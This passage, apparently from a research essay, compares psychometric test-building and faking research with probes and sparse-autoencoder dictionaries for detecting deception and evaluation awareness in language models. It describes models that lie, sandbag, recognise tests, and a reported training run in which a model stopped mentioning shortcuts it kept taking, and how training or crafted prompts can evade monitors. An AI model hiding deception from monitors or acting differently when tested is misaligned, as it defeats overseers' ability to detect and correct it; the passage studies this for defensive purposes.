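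Some of the disagreement came from the choice of words. The Dutch team had left out words about intellect and talent, and its fifth factor was mostly about unconventionality. Translation also caused problems. When German-English bilinguals described themselves in both languages two weeks apart, their answers for a word and its translation correlated at 0.52 on average, and a few pairs hardly correlated at all.

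The factor analyses in these studies used no criterion, but their results still depended on what the researchers put in. Finding a factor again also does not show that it still predicts the same things. A scale for conscientiousness could have the same structure in two countries but predict school grades in only one.

### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Deception probes often do much worse on kinds of deception they were not trained on. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. On the two about insider trading, the probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm its account and 0.706 when it first reported the trade. On the third, about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), the AUROC was 0.606.

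The activations contained the information that the role-play probe needed, but the probe had learned a direction that did not suit the other test sets. Yoo and Skapars reduced the role-play activations to their top 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Using only these components, probes trained on each test set reached at least 0.869 on held-out examples from the same set.

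A probe can also fail by ranking cases in reverse. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained probes mainly on made-up, exaggerated and incomplete answers, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The last column is for a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on, using activations from the later layer recorded after a follow-up question.

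| Kind of lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making false claims about itself in a persuasion game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.13 into 0.87, but the team would need labelled cases of this kind to know to reverse it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* suggests that the model represents a plain fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that the probe responds to something else, such as compliance, that accompanies lying in the training data and honesty in this test.

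The test labels may be partly at fault. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports errors in the labels of the harmful-context lies, and questions whether models trained for lie-detection tests hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. But random label errors would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain an AUROC of 0.13.

Training on more kinds of lie did not reliably help. A mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of the four tests. Von Klinski and colleagues had more success with simple factual statements and orders to answer falsely, which separated truth from obedience. Across three models, their probe's AUROC on the role-played falsehoods was at least 0.900, whichever prompt came before the answer. The comparison suggests that variety in the training data matters less than whether the data removes misleading correlations.

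### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers want to detect it because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

A probe for evaluation awareness can easily learn the format of tests instead. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish standard benchmark questions, many of them multiple-choice, from ordinary user requests of similar length. The probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the ordinary requests. When another model rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect.

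Devbunova next trained a probe on examples of both classes in both formats, so that format no longer predicted the label. The error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe correctly classified every conversational test prompt. But these prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise the collections. When Devbunova tried it on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, it classified none of them as tests, although these prompts also exist to test models.

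### The same probe in a changed model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which changes the activations an input produces. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish prompts that were really unsafe from those that only looked unsafe. Duan then updated the models in various ways and applied the old probes unchanged.

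Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights lowered it that much in about 43% of combinations, and fine-tuning a quantised model this way did so in 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, while the probe for unsafe prompts was the most stable, even though one of the updates trained the model on refusals and safety.

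Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still present but encoded differently. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels, by realigning the new activations with the old ones. In a separate set of trials, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. A researcher can run identical inputs through both versions of a model and see how each activation has changed, whereas the nearest equivalent for questionnaires is to give both language versions to bilingual people. However, Duan did not test deception probes, and the updates were routine.

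Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A model organism is a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers when they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They could use the sign to label each answer by whether the model believed it was being evaluated, without having to ask it.

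The sign's frequency did depend on information about testing. On one set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the prompt included a statement that this was an evaluation. When the prompt included a statement that it was not, the rate was below 1% on every dataset tested.

The researchers built ten probes on the original model and used them to predict the sign in the fine-tuned one. At the position where probes worked best, just before the model began to reason, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets. They also tried twelve directions unrelated to evaluation, and the 95th percentile of these was 0.692. The probe did best on a set of reasoning puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.850, but the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign there with an AUROC of 0.973. On two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness, the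 probe was close to chance.

The probes may have failed because fine-tuning moved the relevant direction, or because they never worked on these inputs. The sign may also differ from the recognition that the probes were built to detect. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model's output had described the question as looking like a test, but not where it had described the user as seeming to test the model. Adding one probe direction to the activations changed how often the sign appeared, Donnelly and colleagues found, although that direction had a median AUROC of only 0.485. Fine-tuning had therefore apparently not made the direction irrelevant. Fitting a probe to the fine-tuned model would show how much of the failure is due to transferring the probes to it.

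Transfer between unrelated models is even harder, because their lists of activations differ in length and their entries don't correspond. One solution is to describe each input by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of another's, the cosine similarities to the anchors would be the same in both. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to safety probes.

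*Rift* (2026) also uses relative descriptions and reports a deception probe that works across model families, ways of eliciting the lie, and languages. This is the best evidence that different models represent deception in a similar way. In its language test, *Rift* padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, which rules out length as the explanation. But the prompts still differ in other ways, so the probe may detect that a model has been asked to lie. Such a probe would not help much with a model that lies unasked.

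### Rare behaviour and false alarms

A probe that works as well in deployment as it did in testing can still give mostly false alarms. Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen explained why in a 1955 paper on psychological tests. The value of a positive result depends on the base rate, or how common the condition is among the people tested.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive responses and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. On a test set that is half deceptive, about 99% of its alarms are correct. Now suppose that in deployment, one response in 10,000 is deceptive. A million responses include 100 deceptive ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest responses, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

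Meehl and Rosen gave a rule for when a positive result is more likely to be right than wrong:

P/(1 − P) > false-alarm rate / detection rate

P is the base rate, which for this detector would need to be above about one deceptive response in 96. They also noted that a test can be less accurate overall than always predicting the more common outcome. In this example, calling every response honest would be right 99.99% of the time, while the detector is right 99.0% of the time. The detector can still be useful because it narrows a million responses down to about 10,000 and keeps nearly all the deceptive ones, but the company would need a cheap way to check those 10,000.

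A second detector with the same error rates would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. About 47% of the responses that both detectors flagged would then be deceptive. Two probes on the same activations are likely to share many errors, so the real figure would be lower.

The AUROC does not depend on the base rate and can hide damage that matters when the behaviour is rare. Duan found that model updates lowered the median AUROC of the probe for high-stakes situations by only 0.014, but the share of cases the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

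Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 honest transcripts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct in this example. To show that most alarms would be correct, a team would need tens of thousands of honest transcripts that resemble the ones in deployment. Honest answers to trivia questions are a poor guide to how the detector will perform on a coding agent, just as hospital visitors in Minneapolis were a poor guide to teenagers.

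### Dictionaries on new text and new models

A dictionary can fail on new cases before anyone chooses a feature from it, because it may no longer rebuild the activations well. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) took an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B and tested it on the chat version. Replacing the activations with the SAE's rebuilt ones raised prediction loss by 0.886 in the chat model and 0.863 in the base model, so the SAE transferred with little extra loss. But the test used ordinary web text, so it didn't show how well the SAE handles a new kind of input. That matters too, since the DeepMind team's SAEs improved with more training on chat data.

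The activations at different layers of one model can differ enough to need separate dictionaries. Nalagatla and colleagues point out that the public collection for Gemma 3 4B contains 34 SAEs, one for each layer. *SharedSAE* (2026) instead trains one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, and gives every model its own encoder and decoder. The shared dictionary rebuilds each model's activations nearly as well as a dictionary made for that model. The researchers can attach another model without changing the dictionary or the descriptions of its features. A team could use this to carry a feature to a new model, but would still have to check that the feature predicts deception there.

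*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) finds that the type of SAE makes little difference to classification accuracy on images unlike the training data.

### Whether unlabelled features generalise better

Many researchers expected features learned without labels to work better on new cases. A probe trained on a narrow set of labelled examples can use anything that separates them, including quirks of that dataset. A dictionary has to account for a wide range of text, and there are no labels to steer it towards such quirks.

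Some evidence supports this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the true dictionary worked very well on new combinations of features in synthetic data. Yoo and Skapars found support in a real model. They had a language model read the transcripts that scored highest and lowest on each principal component and rate how general the contrast seemed. They then trained a probe on the role-play labels using only the 19 components that got the top rating twice. For comparison, they also selected components using labels from the test sets.

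| Test set | Probe on all activations | Probe on components chosen by their meaning | Probe on components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The improvement on insider trading is large, though it comes from one model and one training set. It also depended on how the components were chosen. A probe on the 19 components with the most variance, which are just as unsupervised, did much worse on both tests. So the benefit came mainly from judging which contrasts would carry over, and the lack of labels only made that judgement possible. Yoo and Skapars also computed the components from the role-play transcripts rather than from a wide range of text.

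The direct comparisons with SAEs mostly count against the claim. The DeepMind team and Kantamneni et al. both found that SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes on changed inputs. On the four unfamiliar kinds of lie in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, logistic regression on Gemma 2 27B gave AUROCs of 0.67, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.35 with raw activations, and 0.67, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.31 with SAE features. These scores are close, but they are weak evidence either way because both methods failed on three of the four kinds.

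The argument for the claim also has two gaps. Features found without labels still depend on where the data came from, so an SAE trained on web text may lack features for an agent's tool calls, just as the Dutch word list lacked words for intellect. And once a team uses labels to choose features, coincidences in those labels can distort the choice, just as they can distort a probe.

Better labels have so far produced some of the largest improvements on misleading cases, as with the prompts rewritten in benchmark format and the orders to answer falsely. A team can compare the approaches on its own data by leaving one kind of deception out of training, testing on it, and repeating this for each kind. This gives a more realistic estimate than a random split, but the deception that matters most may be a kind the team has never collected.

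## Whether the measure can be gamed

Gaming is a change in a score without a matching change in the property the score is supposed to measure. Often someone benefits from a particular result, such as a job applicant who wants to look reliable or a company that wants the model it trains to get low deception scores. Even when nobody benefits, a deception score can go wrong on unfamiliar cases or follow a confound.

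### Items that people can see through

A person who wants to look well-adjusted can easily fake an answer to an item about often feeling useless, because it is clear what the item is about and which answer looks better. For *Subtle-obvious ratings of MMPI items*, Christian, Burkhart and Gynther (1978) had 138 students rate how obviously each answer to the 566 MMPI items pointed to a psychological problem. The more obviously an answer pointed to a problem, the less desirable it tended to be (r = −0.78). A faker therefore doesn't need to understand the test, because choosing the more desirable answer usually avoids the one that suggests a problem.

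Keyed scales were supposed to be harder to fake because they also contain "subtle" items, whose link to the criterion is not apparent. Meehl defended such items in 1945. An applicant may know that employers worry about depression, but not that denying "I sometimes tease animals" counts towards a depression score. Subtle items make a scale harder to fake only if they predict the criterion when people answer honestly and still predict it when people fake.

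There is mild evidence that subtle items help prediction when people answer honestly. Gynther, Burkhart and Hovanitz's *Do face-valid items have more predictive validity than subtle items?* (1979) split the MMPI's psychopathic deviance scale into obvious, neutral and subtle items, and compared 210 students' answers with their scores on a nonconformity questionnaire. The obvious items predicted nonconformity best. The subtle items independently added a smaller amount, and the neutral items added nothing. *Treatment Correlates of the MMPI Subtle and Obvious Scores*, by Scott, Schlottmann and colleagues, also found that some subtle scores added to the prediction of how therapy went. But it had only 25 clients and several outcomes, so a few such results could easily be chance.

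Faking seems to remove this small advantage. In *The Predictive Validity of Subtle and Obvious Empirically Derived Psychological Test Items*, Worthington and Schlottmann (1986) used data from 100 male students to find 101 items outside the psychopathic deviance scale that correlated significantly with nonconformity. Another 38 students rated how closely these items and the scale's own items seemed related to mental disorder. Worthington and Schlottmann used the ratings to build a new scale of 21 subtle and 21 obvious items. They then gave both scales to 98 more students, who were told to answer normally, to look good or to look bad. Scores correlated significantly with nonconformity only among the students who answered normally.

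Subtle items could have kept some validity that the experiment was too small to detect. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 33 students, and a correlation would have had to reach about 0.34 to be significant. Still, the results are no evidence that subtle items resisted faking better than obvious ones.

Mihura, Schlottmann and Scott (2000), in *Are the MMPI subtle subscales subtle measures of their scales?*, tested psychiatric outpatients, who are closer to the people the MMPI was made for. Forty of them took the test normally and then again while faking. If subtle items resist faking, the subtle scores from the second test should correlate with the full scores from the first. Mihura and colleagues found no significant correlation, although with 40 people they could have missed one below about 0.3.

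Mihura and colleagues also examined a pattern from earlier studies, in which people who fake good get worse scores on the subtle items. This may be because fakers answer according to an item's apparent meaning and misjudge how it is scored. For example, someone who wants to make a good impression will deny teasing animals, but the denial counts towards depression. Fakers therefore do change their answers to subtle items, but this distorts their scores in the opposite direction from the one they intend. The study found this pattern on some subtle subscales but not all, so a tester can't simply reverse the effect.

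Keying probably selected some subtle items by chance, and the experiment with the 101 items suggests roughly how many. The MMPI has about 516 items outside the psychopathic deviance scale. If none were related to nonconformity, about 26 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level, so up to a quarter of the 101 may have been selected by chance. The proportion is likely to be higher among the subtle items, because items that really are related to nonconformity more often look related to it than items selected by chance do.

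### Faking on factor-based inventories

Scales built by factor analysis have little protection of this kind, because items that correlate strongly usually have similar and fairly obvious content. *Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 1999) combined studies in which people took a personality test twice, once honestly and once with instructions to look good. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland and colleagues, 2006) compared real job applicants with non-applicants. The table gives the average rise in scores, measured in standard deviations.

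| Trait | Told to look good | Job applicants compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The first column shows roughly how much people can raise their scores, and the second how much they do when a job depends on it. The second may also include some real differences, since emotionally stable people could be more likely to apply for certain jobs. Applicants raise their scores mostly on the two traits that nearly every employer wants.

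If every applicant gained 0.45, the employer would still rank them in the same order. Faking distorts the ranking when some people fake more than others, and the distortion is greatest near the top. Suppose one applicant in five raises their score by one standard deviation, the rest answer honestly, and the two groups do not differ in the trait. The fakers will then make up about 55% of the highest-scoring tenth.

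### The MMPI's L, F and K scales

Hathaway and McKinley did not rely on subtle items alone. They added scales that say more about how a person took the test than about any disorder. Macmillan's *A Sample of MMPI®-2 Scales*, a textbook table, gives a typical item for each:

| Scale | Typical item and scored answer | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| L (lie) | Sometimes want to swear: false | The person denies even minor faults |
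| F (infrequency) | Something wrong with mind: true | Exaggeration, careless answering or severe disorder |
| K (correction) | Often feel useless: false | A less obvious attempt to look healthy |

The test's builders made the three scales in different ways. They chose the L items by judgement. These items describe small failings that nearly everyone has, and a sophisticated faker can see through them. F consists of answers that very few people in the Minnesota comparison group gave. K was made mostly by criterion keying. Meehl and Hathaway looked for items that psychiatric patients with normal-looking MMPI profiles answered differently from people who really were well. Such patients had presumably been defensive, so the items should pick up defensiveness.

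All three scales can flag honest answers as distorted. *Objective Personality Testing* notes that some psychotic patients may have scored high on F because they really did have many strange experiences, and that very healthy people may seem to be faking good. James Butcher found high K scores among airline pilot applicants, who had a reason to be defensive, but airlines also attract and select people with few psychological problems.

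Clinicians used L and F mainly to decide whether to trust a profile. They also used K to correct five of the clinical scales:

corrected score = raw score + c·K

The fraction c is 0.5 for hypochondriasis and between 0.2 and 1 for the other four scales. A patient with a raw hypochondriasis score of 12 and a K score of 16 gets a corrected score of 20. The added 8 points make up for symptoms the patient supposedly held back.

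K is meant to be a suppressor, a variable that improves a prediction by removing an irrelevant influence from another variable. Whether it works depends on what else K measures. With all scores in standard deviations, the corrected score correlates with the criterion at

(r_xy + c·r_ky) / √(1 + c² + 2c·r_xk)

Here r_xy is the correlation between the clinical scale and the criterion, r_ky the correlation between K and the criterion, and r_xk the correlation between the clinical scale and K. Suppose the clinical scale correlates with illness at 0.40 and with K at −0.50, and that c is 0.5. If K measures only defensiveness and has no relation to illness, the correction raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.46. But if healthy people also score higher on K, so that K correlates with illness at −0.20, the same correction lowers it to 0.35, because it raises the clinical scores of people who had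 no symptoms to hide.

In practice the correction has not helped much. *Effects of Two MMPI-2 Validity Scales on Basic Scale Relations* compared corrected and uncorrected scores in 692 psychiatric inpatients against the patients' own reports and clinicians' ratings. The corrected scores did not correlate more highly with either. Pearson, which publishes the test, tells users that the correction does not improve validity and sometimes reduces it. K can still serve as a warning, because it is much easier to notice that a person may be defensive than to work out what they would have answered otherwise.

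The same problem could arise if a team subtracted a role-play score from a deception score to get rid of false alarms. The subtraction would help if the role-play score measured only role-play. But if that score also rose when the model deceived someone, subtracting it would remove part of the deception the team wanted to measure.

### Validity scales for language models

Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, tried to give language models validity scales based on those of the MMPI and a similar test. Twenty models answered 524 questions. After most answers, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it was correct. The L scale is the share of wrong answers that a model kept, and K is the share of wrong answers that it bet on. F is the share of answers that it withdrew on questions where at least 85% of the models kept theirs.

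Cacioli judged the confidence reports of four of the models to be uninterpretable. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1, often withdrew an answer and bet on it at the same time, which no other model did on more than 0.6% of questions. The correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being correct averaged −0.20 in these four models and 0.18 in the other 16.

This comparison is less independent than Cacioli presents it. One rule flags a model if it withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones, which necessarily makes the correlation between keeping and correctness negative. Three of the four models met this rule. The average correlation of −0.20 also comes almost entirely from DeepSeek-R1, at −0.80, while the other three were close to zero. The scales do pick out confidence reports that a user should ignore, but an invented model that kept 80% of its answers at random passed the screen,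 even though its reports contained no information.

A psychologist can score the MMPI's L scale without knowing whether the person sometimes wants to swear, because nearly everyone does. But Cacioli's L and K require the right answer to every question, so they measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They would be hard to apply to deception in deployment, where the company doesn't know the truth. The basic assumption that a model has one style of answering is also doubtful, since 12 of the 20 models got different validity results when they had to judge a question before answering it.

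These scales also use the models' answers, not their activations. For activations, the closest equivalent to F may be an SAE's error in reconstructing them. A large error means the activations are unlike those the SAE was trained on, so a team should be wary of any score computed from the features. As with F, the cause could be a fault in the measurement or something unusual the model is doing.

### Training against the score

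When a developer trains a model against a measure, the pressure on the measure is much greater than any a job applicant can apply. Suppose a company subtracts a penalty from the training reward whenever a probe detects deception:

reward = task score − penalty

Suppose the model scores 0.8 on a task if it deceives the user and 0.6 if it is honest, and the penalty for detected deception is 0.3. Honesty then earns a reward of 0.6, detected deception earns 0.5, and deception that the probe misses earns 0.8. If training comes across a change in the activations that hides the deception from the probe, it will reinforce that change over honesty. But training may not find such a change, and honesty may be easier to learn.

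Keeping the probe secret gives little protection when its score is used to train the model. Secrecy hinders a human faker because a person usually takes the test once, sees only the questions, and never learns how much each answer counted. Training, however, changes the model thousands of times according to the score. The model can therefore learn to game the probe even if its input never mentions the probe and nobody works out the probe's weights.

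A probe has no equivalent of a subtle item, a test question with no obvious connection to the trait it measures. Subtle items could fool people because people answer according to what a question appears to mean. Training adjusts whatever lowers the score, and it can adjust an activation with no obvious connection to deception as easily as any other.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an accidental case involving written reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so part of the fall came from the model no longer writing about them. Google gave this as an example of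 why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The result concerns text, so it is only suggestive for activations. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still take the shortcut, but it may be harder to remove a signal from the activations if the behaviour depends on it. It is uncertain whether probes detect signals of that kind. Linear probes have done poorly in steering, which suggests that they often detect signals that accompany a behaviour without producing it. Training could remove such a signal with little effect on the behaviour. Boxo and colleagues also found deception along 20 or more directions, so a model might lose the one that a probe detects and keep the others.

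A company can optimise against a measure without including it in the reward. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest average deception score, and that only half of the variance in these averages reflects real differences in deception. The chosen version will typically score about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, but only about half of that gap will be real. The rest is chance error that lowered its score. A team that retrains its model whenever the probe raises an alarm, until the alarms stop, is also training against the probe, though more slowly.

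### Misleading inputs and flattering results

Outsiders can also try to game the measure. A person who wants help with something harmful has a reason to write a prompt that a harmful-intent monitor will miss. This is closer to faking on a personality test, because the person can change the input to the measurement but not the model. Researchers have shown that both kinds of activation-based measure, probes and dictionary features, can be made to give wrong readings.

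Secrecy is more useful against outsiders than against training, provided that the outsiders can't see the score or infer it from how the company responds. A private probe therefore has an advantage over a public dictionary. Anyone can run Google's open Gemma models with their public SAEs and compute every feature, as if a personality test were sold with its scoring key.

Researchers can also get a misleadingly good score, without changing the model or its inputs, by testing many probes and reporting only the best. Suppose a team tests 200 probes, one for each combination of 40 layers and five rules for choosing tokens, on 50 deceptive and 50 honest transcripts. Even if none of the probes can detect deception, their AUROCs will vary by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the probes were independent, the best would reach about 0.66. Real probes on neighbouring layers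 share much of their error, so the best would score somewhat lower, but a team that reported only that score would still seem to have found a probe that detects deception better than chance.

Dictionaries leave even more room for this. The team chooses among tens of thousands of features and can also name a feature after seeing the passages on which it is active. Someone looking for a "deception" feature could give that name to one that responds to apologies, broken promises and unpaid bills. Both the researcher and the paper's readers may sincerely believe the label.

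Selective results are fairly easy to guard against. The team can fix the layer, the token rule and the name before looking at the test data, and report how many versions it tried. Better still, someone else can hold the test transcripts and score the final measure once. None of this helps against training pressure, because a measure that passed a fair test can stop working after the next round of training.

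### A dictionary kept for auditing

One response to training pressure is to keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the finished model. A broad dictionary of features seems well suited to this because it has thousands of features to examine. If training has taught a model to evade one deception probe, some of these features might still be active when the model deceives.

How much protection this gives depends on how far the other features overlap with the probe. Suppose training moves the activations by a distance a against the probe's direction w. Along a feature's direction v, they then move by

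−a·cos(v, w)

If training moves activations only along the probe's direction, a feature at right angles to the probe is unaffected, and one with a cosine of 0.5 loses half as much as the probe does. In a layer with thousands of activations, almost every feature is nearly at right angles to any given probe. But the features about deception, which the auditors need, are the most likely to overlap with a deception probe. Real training can also move activations in other directions, so even a feature with a small cosine may be affected.

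A second probe kept out of training would have much the same advantage. The team could train several probes on different kinds of deception, use one during development and reserve the others. SAE probes have often done worse than ordinary ones, so the reserved probes would probably detect a known kind of deception better than dictionary features would. The main protection therefore comes from keeping the measure out of training, and the lack of labels adds little.

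The case for a dictionary is stronger when the auditors don't know what to look for, because a reserved probe can only detect the property it was trained to detect. With a dictionary, the auditors can compare the features that are active before and after training and notice, for example, that one concerned with hiding information is active more often while the deception score has fallen. They would also find many false leads. If they tested 32,768 features at the 5% level, about 1,600 would appear to have changed even if none had. Training also alters the activations, so a feature may no longer mean what it meant in the old model.

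Either kind of measure loses this protection once the company acts on the results often enough. If auditors find a suspicious feature and the developers retrain the model until it stops activating, its inactivity is no longer good evidence, because the training targeted it. A company could keep several measures in reserve and retire each one after using it to change the model. It would run out of good deception probes fairly soon, because each needs its own labelled cases. A dictionary has many more features, but only a few are likely to relate to deception.

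## Combining discovery with keying

Jane Loevinger proposed using the strategies together ten years before Hase and Goldberg compared them as rivals. Loevinger (1957) argued against relying on prediction alone and divided construct validity into substantive, structural and external components. Many test builders now treat these as three stages of building a test.

### Content, structure, then an outside criterion

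The substantive stage comes before any statistics. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, an article on common faults in scale construction, recommends a thorough literature review or a survey of experts to produce a clear definition and a broad pool of items. Loevinger wanted the pool to be wider than the tester's own theory, so that the answers could show the theory to be wrong. In the structural stage, the tester checks, usually with factor analysis, whether the items correlate as the definition predicts. If anxiety is defined as a single trait, for example, the anxiety items should not split into two unrelated groups. In the external stage, the tester relates the scale to other measures and to outcomes.

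Unlike keying, Loevinger's sequence uses the outside criterion mainly to test a scale that theory and structure have already shaped. Oosterveld and colleagues distinguish two reasons for relating a questionnaire to a criterion: to support the claim that it measures a construct, and to make it useful for prediction.

Test builders often skip the first stage. *Construct Diversity in Measures of Helicopter Parenting in Emerging Adulthood* reviews scales for over-involved parenting and finds that most of their builders went straight to factor loadings. Factor analysis can only organise the items it is given, so such a scale can look tidy and still omit part of what the parents do. A team that searches a feature dictionary for "deception" skips the same stage, unless it has already decided whether role-play and honest mistakes count as deception.

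### Rebuilding the MMPI scales

The best-known attempt to combine the strategies began with scales that Hathaway and McKinley had keyed to patients sixty years earlier. Simms, Casillas and colleagues described two faults that keying had left in them in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Restructured Clinical Scales of the MMPI–2* (2005). The scales shared items, including 20 that appeared in both hypochondriasis and hysteria. Individual scales also mixed different kinds of content. Some of the 60 hysteria items are about physical symptoms and others about being well adjusted, and a person can reach a moderately high score through either kind.

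Auke Tellegen and colleagues published restructured scales in 2003. They started with demoralization, their name for the general distress common to all the clinical scales. They looked for it in the scales for depression and psychasthenia (anxiety and obsessive doubt) using principal-components analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. They kept items that loaded on the first component before rotation, or that loaded in opposite directions on components for positive and negative emotion. They then added suitable items from the rest of the test, which brought the demoralization scale to 24 items.

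Next they looked for the distinctive core of each clinical scale by analysing its items together with the demoralization items. Demoralization always came out as the first component, and they took as the core the next one that made psychological sense and that they had not already assigned to another scale. For the paranoia scale, the second component was cynicism, which they had made the core of hysteria, so they took the third, ideas of persecution. For the schizophrenia scale, University of Minnesota Press' *MMPI-2 Training Slides* (2015) describe the core as unusual sensory experiences and disordered thinking.

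Tellegen and colleagues built a short "seed" scale from each core, using items with plain content that correlated with one another and differed from those in the other seeds. No item could belong to two seeds. Finally, they searched all 567 items of the test for others that correlated with one seed but not with the rest. This gave eight restructured scales besides demoralization. They left out masculinity-femininity and social introversion, which they did not consider basic dimensions of mental disorder.

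The restructuring combined factor analysis with judgements about content, and none of these steps selected items by diagnosis. The old patient groups still influenced the result, because they had determined which items were in each clinical scale.

### What the restructured scales gained and lost

Simms and colleagues tested the scales on 285 clients of a psychology clinic and 567 military veterans. The new scales used 60% fewer items, were at least as internally consistent, and were more distinct from one another. Among the clinic clients, the average correlation between scales fell from 0.60 to 0.42, and the correlation between psychasthenia and schizophrenia fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

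Distress explains much of the overlap between the original psychasthenia and schizophrenia scales, which correlated with demoralization at 0.92 and 0.84. If demoralization were all they had in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.92 × 0.84, or 0.77. For the restructured versions, the same calculation gives 0.78 × 0.50, or 0.39. The extraction was incomplete, since the new psychasthenia scale still correlates with demoralization at 0.78 and so is still largely a measure of distress.

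The psychologist David Nichols objected that disorders are complex syndromes, and that a scale reduced to one theme would predict them less well. Comparing the two sets of scales on narrow criteria therefore favoured the new ones. Nichols wanted tests against harder criteria, such as diagnoses. Simms and colleagues included scales for personality disorders from another questionnaire, which come closer to this. The table pairs four of them with clinical scales of related content, using the clinic sample. The last column follows from the published correlations by the formula for two predictors:

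R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two scores with the criterion, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other.

| Personality disorder | Original clinical scale | Restructured scale | Demoralization | Restructured scale plus demoralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial | 0.51 (psychopathic deviance) | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Paranoid | 0.50 (paranoia) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
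| Schizotypal | 0.75 (schizophrenia) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Borderline | 0.71 (psychopathic deviance) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Nichols was partly right. The original scales did better on schizotypal and borderline disorder, both of which involve a good deal of distress. But adding the demoralization score back to the restructured scales recovers nearly all of the difference for schizotypal disorder and more than all of it for borderline disorder, so most of what the restructuring removed is still available in a separate score. Two scores do have an advantage over one, and all of these measures are self-reports, which probably raises every figure in the table.

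That reply does not work for hysteria. The restructured scale measures cynicism and correlates with the original at −0.12. Another restructured scale covers the physical complaints, but the original patients typically combined these with claims to be well adjusted, and no restructured scale covers that combination. Decades of research on the old hysteria scale therefore don't apply to the new one, and Simms and colleagues warn against using the two sets of scales interchangeably.

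Nichols also considered the new scales redundant. Later data from 78,159 people in 25 clinical samples supported this, since each restructured scale correlated more highly with another existing MMPI-2 scale than with its parent scale. This overlap makes the scales less original but doesn't reduce their accuracy. They became the core of a shorter test, which the University of Minnesota's *MMPI-2-RF Technical Manual* (2008) describes as having 338 items and 51 scales.

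An AI team could restructure its probes in a similar way. Suppose it has keyed separate probes to false reports, concealed goals and harmful requests, and all three scores rise whenever the model departs from its instructions. The team could estimate that shared component and subtract it from each probe's direction. The MMPI results suggest keeping the shared component as a separate score and checking whether each reduced probe still detects the behaviour it is named after.

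### Adding labels to a dictionary

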